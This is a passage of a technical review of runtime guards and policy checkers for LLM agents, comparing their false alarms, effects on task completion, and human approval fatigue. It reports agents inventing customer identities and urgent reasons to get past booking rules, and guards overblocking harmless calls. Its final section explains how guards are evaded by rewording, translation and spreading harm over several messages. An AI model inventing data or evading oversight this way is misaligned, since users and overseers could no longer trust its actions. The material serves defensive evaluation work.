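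Guards that rely on a language model make the same kind of mistake. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that 43.6% of 307 false alarms from one such guard came from harmless uses of sensitive tools.

### What a condition on history buys

A rule can be more selective if it uses the run's history. The payee rule, for example, fires only on transfers to a payee who doesn't appear in earlier account data. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule that fires on an email only if its recipient is missing from the contacts in earlier tool results. The table compares each rule with the generic rule it refines, using the GPT-4o recordings.

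| Rule | Detection rate | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace: email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These rates are lower than those in the previous table because each row covers one rule instead of all five. The payee rule still fires on legitimate payments to new payees, which are the ones the user would be asked to confirm under R1.

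With so few harmless runs, the differences could be due to chance, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled the recordings of many models. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee condition removed 75 alarms and added none. Among 1,376 harmless workspace runs, the contact condition removed 37 and added none. They used an exact McNemar test, which checks whether changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain, and got *p* = 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for banking and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for workspace.

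These tiny values are less impressive than they look, because the stricter rule can fire only where the generic rule also fires. It could never have added an alarm, so the test rejects a possibility that the formulas already exclude. The size of the reduction is more informative. In the pooled runs, it was 10.7 percentage points for banking and 2.7 for workspace. The median drop in banking across 22 models was 8 points, so the 20-point drop for GPT-4o was unusually large.

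A firm would also need such conditions for more than one type of action. When Kekatos and colleagues added both refinements to the full set of five rules, the false alarm rate across all four kinds of work fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other rules still fired. The detection rate fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

### What the recordings leave out

R1 depends on whether the user confirmed a payment, not on whether the payee is known. Kekatos and colleagues could not test this kind of rule on AgentDojo, and an audit of the three benchmarks shows why. The table gives the share of runs or records that contain each piece of information.

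| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Payee or recipient | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | none | none | none |
| State before and after | none | none | none |

Each AgentDojo run contains exactly one message from the user, which sets the task. An approval is a reply to a proposal, and the user has no chance to reply, so a better search of the text would not find any approvals. The rules don't count the original request as an approval, so they fire even when the agent does exactly what the user asked.

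Tau-bench, the benchmark of customer-service transactions, has policies that require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything, and its runs contain about seven user messages on average. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs and found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of them, compared with 0.6% for STAC. Agents' records can therefore contain approvals, and the attack benchmarks lack them because of how people designed those benchmarks.

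Even so, a confirmation rule would fire often on these tau-bench runs. Of the runs, 88.7% contain a change, and the search found a prior confirmation in only about 59% of those. In the other 41%, either the agent broke the policy or the search missed the user's wording. Tau-bench has no labels for attacks, so it can't show how many the rule would detect.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

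- the time, the actor, the tool and the action
- the object, the recipient and the source
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state before and after the event
- the trust domain, which separates trusted sources from untrusted ones

For the Harlow payment, the approval field could point to the message in which the user confirmed 1,840 euros, and the 24-hour period in R2 would start at the recorded time. The software that runs the agent has this information when it makes the call, so recording it takes little extra work. However, the approval field will stay empty in any benchmark that never lets the user reply.

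### When attacks are rare

In the GPT-4o recordings from AgentDojo, harmful runs far outnumber harmless ones. An office would hope for the opposite. Suppose that attackers succeed in 1% of an agent's runs and that the five generic rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. In 10,000 runs, the rules would produce

- 70 alarms from the 100 attacked runs (70.1%)
- 2,901 alarms from the 9,900 harmless runs (29.3%)

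Only 70 of the 2,971 alarms, or about 2.4%, would be real. In general, if π is the share of runs that are attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

π · detection / (π · detection + (1 − π) · benign firing)

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of the checker's detection rate to its firing rate on harmless runs. For the generic rules this ratio is 2.4, so an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 2.4%. The payee rule is only slightly better, with a ratio of 2.9 on the GPT-4o banking runs. For half the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 99, so a checker that detected 70% of attacks could fire on no more than 0.7% of harmless runs.

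Published evaluations seldom show how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. The paper also tested AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Using Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, only 9.6% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs, and 32.0% of its alarms would be real at the same 2% rate.

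The share of alarms that are real depends on the kind of harmless work an agent does as much as on the number of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that, at the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of one trained detector's alarms would be real if all the other runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A firm whose agent pays bills all day should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose agent books travel.

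*StepShield* (2026) compares a guard made of fixed patterns with a language model that judges each case. The pattern guard caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also fired on 78% of harmless cases, while the language model caught 95.4% and fired on 5.6% of harmless cases. With 8.1% of cases rogue, 91% of the pattern guard's alarms were false, compared with about 40% of the language model's. If only 1% of cases were rogue, about 85% of the language model's alarms would be false. ShieldAgent's false positive rate of 4.8% would lead to a similar share of false alarms.

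### The price of a false block

A shield checks every call, so small error rates add up over a run. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of 30 calls is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of calls and its errors are independent, a run of 30 calls has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors in real runs are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few difficult runs, they affect fewer runs than this calculation suggests, but the problem remains. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, set a detector to flag 5% of the calls in control episodes, where nobody asked the agent to reveal a secret, and found that halting at any alarm would stop most harmless episodes.

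A checker can wrongly block well under 1% of calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker uses a language model rather than a formal logic to judge calls against written rules. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real calls. A slower second stage, which reconsidered the calls flagged by the first, reduced the rate to 0.4%. By the formula above, the chance of at least one false block in 30 calls falls from 93% to 11%. However, the full system missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, up from 6.6% for the first stage alone.

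Language models used as guards don't automatically have low false alarm rates. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several models as guards on single steps from AgentDojo. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step, but its overall accuracy of 55.7% implies that it flagged about 62% of the safe ones. The paper's own trained guard flagged about 7% of the safe steps and missed about a tenth of the unsafe ones.

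The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. Anthropic returns the reason for the block to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false block usually means one retry. If every false block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-block rate would be a serious problem in long runs. Replayed recordings can't show whether a blocked task would have failed, because nobody reran the agent.

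Experiments with live agents do measure lost tasks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent without a guard completed 61.87% of safe tasks. A model-based guard called EMBGuard raised false alarms on 26.76% of safe instructions when it checked the agent's plan, and completion fell to 45.15%. If every false alarm had simply ended the task, one would expect

61.87% × (1 − 0.2676) ≈ 45.3%

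When the guard also received an image of the scene, its false positive rate was 18.12% and completion was 50.67%, close to the 50.66% that the same calculation gives. In this benchmark, a false alarm therefore seems to have made the whole task fail.

Some guards improve results overall despite their false alarms. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested rules learned from records of coding agents that had gone wrong. With these rules, Claude Code completed less of its harmless work (42.0% instead of 49.0%) and refused too much in 58 of 300 cases. Yet the share of tasks completed fully and without abnormal actions rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, because the unguarded agent often did something wrong. The tasks included adversarial steps. In an office where such steps are rare, the rules would still cause needless refusals but would have fewer bad actions to prevent.

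### Asking a person

A checker can send a flagged call to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. In the example with 10,000 runs, the reviewer would see about 41 harmless runs for every attack. People in that position tend to stop reading and approve everything, a habit known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50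 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Even if the true refusal rate is several times higher, a person's approval adds less safety than it seems to. If a checker raises an alarm on 70.1% of attacks and people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous actions it asks them about, together they would stop less than 10% of attacks.

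Asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

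The rule-writers chose "ask" 81.4% of the time. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Their rules and decisions together blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. Yan doesn't establish why, but people who have written rules may trust the system more. A firm that replaced some of its prohibitions with "ask" could weaken its protection.

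Some people turn off approval prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A prompt that names a script, for example, doesn't show what the script deletes.

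Some systems try to learn from past approvals, which is risky because people may approve out of fatigue. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. The paper draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they answer permission requests. If the office user clicks "yes" to ten new payees in a row, the checker shouldn't treat R1 as no longer important.

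Asking users about larger decisions helps. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands can do little damage, also reduces prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut prompts by 84%. But a sandbox can't contain a bank transfer, so payments still need a rule like R1. If the firm pays few new suppliers, R1 will produce few questions, and each can state the payee and the amount.

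### Logging instead of blocking

A checker that only logs its alarms never interrupts a task, so it can tolerate a much higher false alarm rate. Kekatos and colleagues consider their generic rules suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking. Someone still has to read the log, and at a 1% attack rate the rules would select almost 30% of all runs. Reviewers could begin with the largest payments or with alarms from the more selective rules.

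The disadvantage of logging alone is that the harm has usually happened by the time anyone reads the log. Of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, the rules fired before the final harmful call in 1,012 and at that call in another 342. A shield could have intervened in time in all 1,354 of these cases, but a log would only help the firm recover the money or prevent a repeat.

A checker that works well for logging may be the wrong one for blocking. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares models that predict which permissions a task needs, so that the system can remove the rest. RoBERTa-large granted fewer unnecessary permissions than Claude Haiku, but it removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku. The paper favors RoBERTa-large if the system only observes, because its mistakes then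 don't interrupt any work. If the system enforces the predictions, those 21% of tasks would fail, so Claude Haiku is the better choice where keeping the agent working matters most. A firm that has been logging for months would therefore need to recount false alarms before letting the same checker block calls.

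## What agents do after an action is blocked

Even if the checker is right to block a call, the result depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the checker stops the unconfirmed payment to Harlow. The agent may ask the user to confirm and then pay. It may propose the same payment until it runs out of calls, or give up and leave the invoice unpaid. Or it may get the money to Harlow by breaking another rule, for example by recording a confirmation that the user never gave. The firm wants safe success, which means completing the task without a violation.

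### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured safe success in 2,970 runs of tau-bench. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with every combination of two small open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three designs.

- Tool-Calling: the model proposes calls, and they run at once.
- Triad: the same model plans the next step, writes the call and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects it. The verifier's prompt contains general checks but not the company's policy.
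- Triad-Safety: the verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

After a rejection, the model gets the reason and proposes another action. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the third runs anyway.

A run is a success if the final database matches the benchmark's target, and a safe success if an audit program also finds no violation in the trace. The remaining successes are unsafe:

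unsafe success = success − safe success

The audit checks for changes made before the agent verifies the customer's identity, irreversible transactions made without explicit customer consent, and invented data. The table gives the success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
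| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers spot violations well but agents can't then find a compliant alternative. Dantas and colleagues similarly attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes, but warn that it comes from a single study and needs replication.

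The Tool-Calling column doesn't fit this explanation. With no verifier, safe success was already between 0% and 2.6%. Adding a verifier raised it slightly for GLM-4-9B, left it near zero for GPT-OSS-20B, and hardly changed overall success for either model. Blocking therefore can't be the main reason safe success was so low.

### Invented identifiers

A more likely reason is that the agents made up data. The audit found invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs and 68.9% of GLM-4-9B's airline runs. In one retail run, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted this invented identity and the run counted as a success.

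That run did not use the verifier, which would probably have allowed the lookup anyway. The verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, because the agent needs those tools to verify anyone. The most common violation therefore involved a step that the verifier was instructed not to block.

Sah and colleagues propose "strict grounding gates", programs that reject any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. They didn't test them, but Anand and colleagues tested something similar. On the patient-intake tasks where agents often registered patients with the wrong details, one of MENTOR's rules compared those details with what the agent had looked up. With that rule, no successful run contained a mismatch. In the office, a similar rule could require every account number in a transfer to appear in an earlier tool result. It would stop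 an invented account number, but not one that an attacker had planted in an email.

The audit may also have been too strict. Sah and colleagues present one run as an example of safe recovery. A customer claims to have booked a flight ten hours ago and demands a refund, but the record shows an older booking. The verifier blocks the refund, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a human. The run used GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on an airline task, a combination with a reported safe success rate of 0.0%. Either the run wasn't included in that figure, or the audit found a violation that Sah and colleagues didn't notice.

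### What the 94% and the recovery rates count

The best-known figure from the study is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. The abstract gives this as a share of actions, while the introduction and conclusion give it as a share of episodes. According to the results section, it is the share of non-compliant proposals that the verifier stopped, which was 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, that counted as three interceptions.

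Even as a share of proposals, the 94.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the audit. If 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained invented data, then at least 600 of the 690 runs with a verifier did. For those violations to be only 6% of the total, the verifier would have had to reject about 10,000 others. But the whole study recorded 2,414 unbroken series of rejections, and over 95% of these were single rejections. The 94.1% must therefore leave out most of what the audit counted as a violation.

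Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that end in success, safe or not. They report recovery rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to nearly zero on retail tasks. But the near-zero figure covers only what they class as safety rejections, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of those in retail. After rejections on policy grounds, about 17% of its retail runs succeeded, as did 6% of GLM-4-9B's. These rates are close to the models' usual success rates.

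Across the 1,980 runs with a verifier, success depended more on tool errors than on rejections.

| What happened in the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither a rejection nor a tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of rejections, because agents may get more of them on harder tasks. Still, a rejection alone was associated with a drop of less than three percentage points. Sah and colleagues also write that the agent looped or stalled in nearly 85% of interventions. But most series of rejections ended after one, so the agent's next proposal usually got past the verifier. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a turn, so the rule that lets the last proposal through made little difference. Counting those runs as failures changed the outcome of one run.

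The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Triad calls a model to plan and to verify at every turn, even when it blocks nothing, so much of this extra computation would not apply to a logic engine.

The study's verifier was a small prompted model judging calls it had written itself, so the study provides little evidence about norm checkers in the strict sense. Giving these agents more turns didn't help much either. In separate retail tests with GPT-OSS-20B, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it as far as 80 brought no further gain.

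### When a refusal is the right result

The effects of blocking are clearer when the checks are exact and the models are stronger. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four short programs to the airline tasks of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Each program checks a proposed change against the database and one policy rule. If the change breaks the rule, the program blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

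With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

One program, which blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, produced nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the policy, so if a customer talks the agent into a forbidden cancellation, the tool carries it out and the final database is wrong. A block can complete such a task on its own because the right result is that nothing changes, and the agent only has to tell the customer no. On the 26 tasks where a program intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, but about two thirds of those runs still failed. The programs added little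 on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) separates tasks where the agent must refuse something from tasks where it must make a permitted change. It compares an unguarded GPT-5.4 agent with two guards that also use GPT-5.4. PolicyGuard checks each call that would change data and, if it blocks the call, explains what is missing. The PolicyGuide guard follows the conversation on a flowchart of the policy and gives the agent the next required step before each reply. The table shows the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded.

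| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, refuse | 75.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Airline, act | 19.2% | 19.2% | 34.6% |
| Retail, refuse | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Retail, act | 57.9% | 58.9% | 59.8% |
| Telecom, refuse | 44.2% | 48.8% | 72.1% |
| Telecom, act | 4.2% | 2.8% | 54.9% |

On the airline tasks, checking each call made the agent refuse perfectly but didn't help it carry out permitted changes. PolicyGuide did help with those. Its largest gain was in telecom, but that gain has little to do with recovery after a block. Much of the agent's work there is asking customers to test and change settings on their own phones, so a guard that runs only when the agent tries to change data often has nothing to check.

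The guidance had to arrive at the right moment. On 40 retail tasks, putting the whole flowchart in the agent's prompt lowered the score from 57.5% to 35.0%, whereas PolicyGuide raised it to 72.5%. PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee compliance, because it stops only the first unauthorised change after each user message. An agent that ignores the advice can repeat the blocked call and succeed.

### MENTOR's advice

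MENTOR suggests an allowed call whenever it blocks one. Anand and colleagues tested it in four workplaces from a benchmark they built. The table shows the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded, without a shield and with MENTOR's written advice.

| Agent | Office operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% → 21% | 7% → 9% | 5% → 18% | 34% → 36% |
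| Qwen3 | 28% → 64% | 44% → 77% | 16% → 28% | 32% → 57% |
| Qwen3.6 | 62% → 72% | 56% → 65% | 39% → 40% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemma 4 | 55% → 77% | 42% → 79% | 18% → 25% | 41% → 66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% → 77% | 49% → 63% | 21% → 40% | 34% → 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% → 72% | 58% → 72% | 23% → 26% | 55% → 64% |

The last two agents are proprietary and the others have open weights. Every score rose with the shield, and Gemma 4 with the shield did better in all four workplaces than either proprietary agent without it. Small differences mean little, though, because results vary between sets of runs. Without a shield, Qwen3 completed 44% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in this set and 33% in another.

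Llama 3.1 didn't always follow MENTOR's advice. In one task, it tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the inventory check. The agent made other calls instead, tried to give the milk again, and left the patient untreated. The agent succeeded when MENTOR directly changed the probabilities of its words. On another benchmark, though, written advice alone raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

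Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three other guards. AgentSpec used the rules that MENTOR's own translation loop had written for it, and Progent wrote its own during each run. DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge calls against a written policy. Averaged over the four open-weight agents and four workplaces, single runs succeeded at these rates:

| Guard | Success rate |
|---|---|
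| None | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% |
| Progent | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 51% |
| MENTOR, written advice | 65% |

AgentSpec's small advantage over no guard nearly disappears when a task counts as a success only if all five runs succeed. By that standard, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the average success rate was 32% without a guard, 33% with AgentSpec and 47% with MENTOR.

In some runs, agents got stuck after a block. In one task, the user asks for a business-class flight that the manual doesn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting economy, and five runs ended with no flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation first. The agent couldn't get it, because agents in these tests receive the whole task at the start and never talk to anyone. The results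 therefore don't show how well MENTOR would handle R1, where the right response to a block is to ask the user.

An explanation can also point the agent towards another violation. The unshielded agents that invented urgent reasons for flying business class did so after the booking tool rejected their requests with a message that an urgent reason was required. MENTOR's message suggested the economy booking, which the agent could try without lying.

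### Plans with a way back

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart with conditions on its branches. For the Harlow invoice, the agent might plan to look up the payee and, if the payee is new, ask the user for approval, then pay if the user agrees and stop otherwise. An automatic verifier checks that each step meets the conditions of its tool, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the agent revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests.

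While the agent works, a monitor checks every call against the same formal rules. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it doesn't break the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can still see the remaining steps of the plan. For example, an agent that tried to pay Harlow too early would see that its next step was to ask the user.

The table shows the share of tau²-bench tasks that agents completed without a violation. AgentSpec enforced the same rules in its own format, with no plan.

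| Model | Airline: no guard | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guard | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |

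AgentSpec raised safe success for three of the four models on airline tasks but lowered it for all four on retail tasks, while Soteria raised it for all four on both. Some of Soteria's advantage probably comes from the plan rather than from recovery after a block. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 made the change in only 57% of the retail tasks that required one. In 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human instead, so agents can evidently give up even when nothing blocks them.

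He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, and 38% without a violation. With the monitor, it again completed 62%, with no violations. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60%. Agents could therefore still finish tasks after being blocked when they had a plan to return to, contrary to what *The Verifier Tax* would suggest.

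These results mostly come from single runs, and they were less impressive when a test was repeated. Over five runs with GPT-5.4 mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% on airline tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping intervals. Soteria had only three attempts at each plan in that test. The finding of no violations also covers only the formal rules, some of which He and colleagues corrected or added while auditing the results. Preventing violations sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed. On a third benchmark with long file and document tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks unguarded, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without violations.

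### Is the problem blocking or a lack of guidance?

Mou and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone else, although their guard is a trained language model with no formal rules. They used it in two ways while attackers planted instructions in AgentDojo. In one design, the run ends when the guard detects an attack. In the other, the agent receives the guard's analysis and carries on. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

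| Design | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Give feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Ending the run and giving the agent feedback both stopped nearly all attacks, but only feedback let the agent continue the user's task. With Qwen2.5-14B, ending the run cut completed tasks from 42.6% to 36.5%, while feedback kept them at 42.7%. The design that ends runs also had a separate input filter, which may account for some of the difference.

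The content of the feedback also affected the results. On the ASB benchmark, Mou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B either the guard's full analysis or only its safety rating. With the rating alone, 26.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52.5% of its tasks, about the same as with no guard. With the analysis, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58.1% of its tasks. The analysis explains why a call is dangerous but doesn't suggest a better one, so an explanation can help on its own. But the explanation has to come from an accurate guard. When a weaker guard gave the feedback on AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 24.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no guard.

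The low safe success in *The Verifier Tax* seems better explained by weak agents that invented data, and a verifier instructed to let them search with it, than by blocking or a lack of guidance. Safe success was already low before a verifier was added, and the verifier gave reasons for its rejections.

In the other studies, blocking without guidance worked well when the agent only had to refrain from something. When the agent still had a task to finish, blocking alone often made little difference to how often it finished safely, and the systems that added guidance did better. It is uncertain how much of that improvement is due to guidance, because MENTOR and Soteria also differ from AgentSpec in the rules they can express and in how far they look ahead. A fair test would run MENTOR twice with identical rules, once with its advice and once with only the word "blocked". Nobody seems to have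 done this for a shield based on formal logic.

In the meantime, a firm can add guidance with little effort. The message for R1 could tell the agent to ask the user to confirm 1,840 euros for Harlow. Some rules, such as a ban on payments to a certain country, leave no compliant alternative. For those, the message should tell the agent to stop and report the problem, so that it has a permitted way to finish and less reason to look for a way around the rule.

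## Evasion by rewording, substitute actions and false records

After an action is blocked, an agent may find a way around the rule by accident, but an attacker looks for one deliberately. The attacker can reword text that the checker has to interpret, get the same effect as a prohibited action from one that no rule names, or plant a false record in the history that the checker relies on.

### What rewording can change

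R1 compares the payee and amount of a transfer with those in a confirmation. If the checker reads all of these from structured fields, an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing an email. Rewording matters when a program has to interpret free text, for example when a labeler decides whether the user confirmed a payment. It also matters for keyword lists, and Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat the one in their evacuation monitor.

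The closest measurements come from guard models, which judge a whole action or message instead of supplying single predicates. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 steps from AgentDojo runs. They changed only the user's request, keeping the tool call, history and correct answer the same. Six versions reworded the request in English and five translated it. One changed only the spacing, to show how often verdicts change for no good reason.

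For the general-purpose models, English rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than altered spacing did. Translation had a larger effect, especially into less common languages. The four least stable guards were trained specifically to judge agents. The table shows how many percentage points more of their verdicts changed than with altered spacing.

| Guard | English rewording | Translation |
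|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 7.7 |

TS-Guard is the guard Mou and colleagues trained. The ShieldAgent in this test is a fine-tuned model, not the rule-based system of the same name described earlier.

Translating a request can make a guard's verdicts better or worse. ShieldAgent raised fewer false alarms in every translation. But Nemotron Nano 9B's attack detection rate fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic, and several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless steps. The effect on a single request can also be much larger than the average. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

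Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when its input didn't include the request. Rewording a request can't change the verdicts of a guard that doesn't use it, but such a guard couldn't enforce R1, which depends on what the user said.

These results don't measure resistance to a determined attacker, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request, not the attacker's text, and didn't design the rewordings to fool a guard.

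Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found much larger effects in six guards that judge a chatbot's answers instead of tool calls. They counted an answer as unstable if at least one paraphrase of it received the opposite label. Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently rated safe were unstable, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. The second range is rough because the group probably contained few answers (its percentages include 50%, 60% and 75%) and because a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning.

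Their way of counting is closer to what an attacker faces, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each rewording had an independent 1.4% chance of changing a verdict, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

A checker that logs every block would at least show the firm the failed attempts.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. Using the average score as the target made the guards more stable but less accurate, because they rated everything as safer. A target that followed the main cluster of scores, with a slight lean towards caution, worked better. It cut the average rate of changed labels by 45% to 81%, and accuracy rose for five of the six guards.

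### Harm spread over several messages

An attacker can also divide a harmful request into messages that look innocent one by one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use linear temporal logic to detect this in chat conversations, without any tool calls. Each position in the trace holds one user message and the model's reply. Ten formulas describe forbidden patterns, such as

F(harmful_objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ assistance))

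where X means "at the next position". The pattern occurs if the user states a harmful aim, then asks the model to continue, and the model gives substantive help without refusing. A request alone never completes a pattern, so the monitor doesn't penalise a conversation in which the model refused. SpecGuard can hold back each reply until it has checked that the reply completes no pattern.

Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models on three sets of conversations. For each set, the table shows the results for SpecGuard and for the guard model that detected the largest number of harmful conversations.

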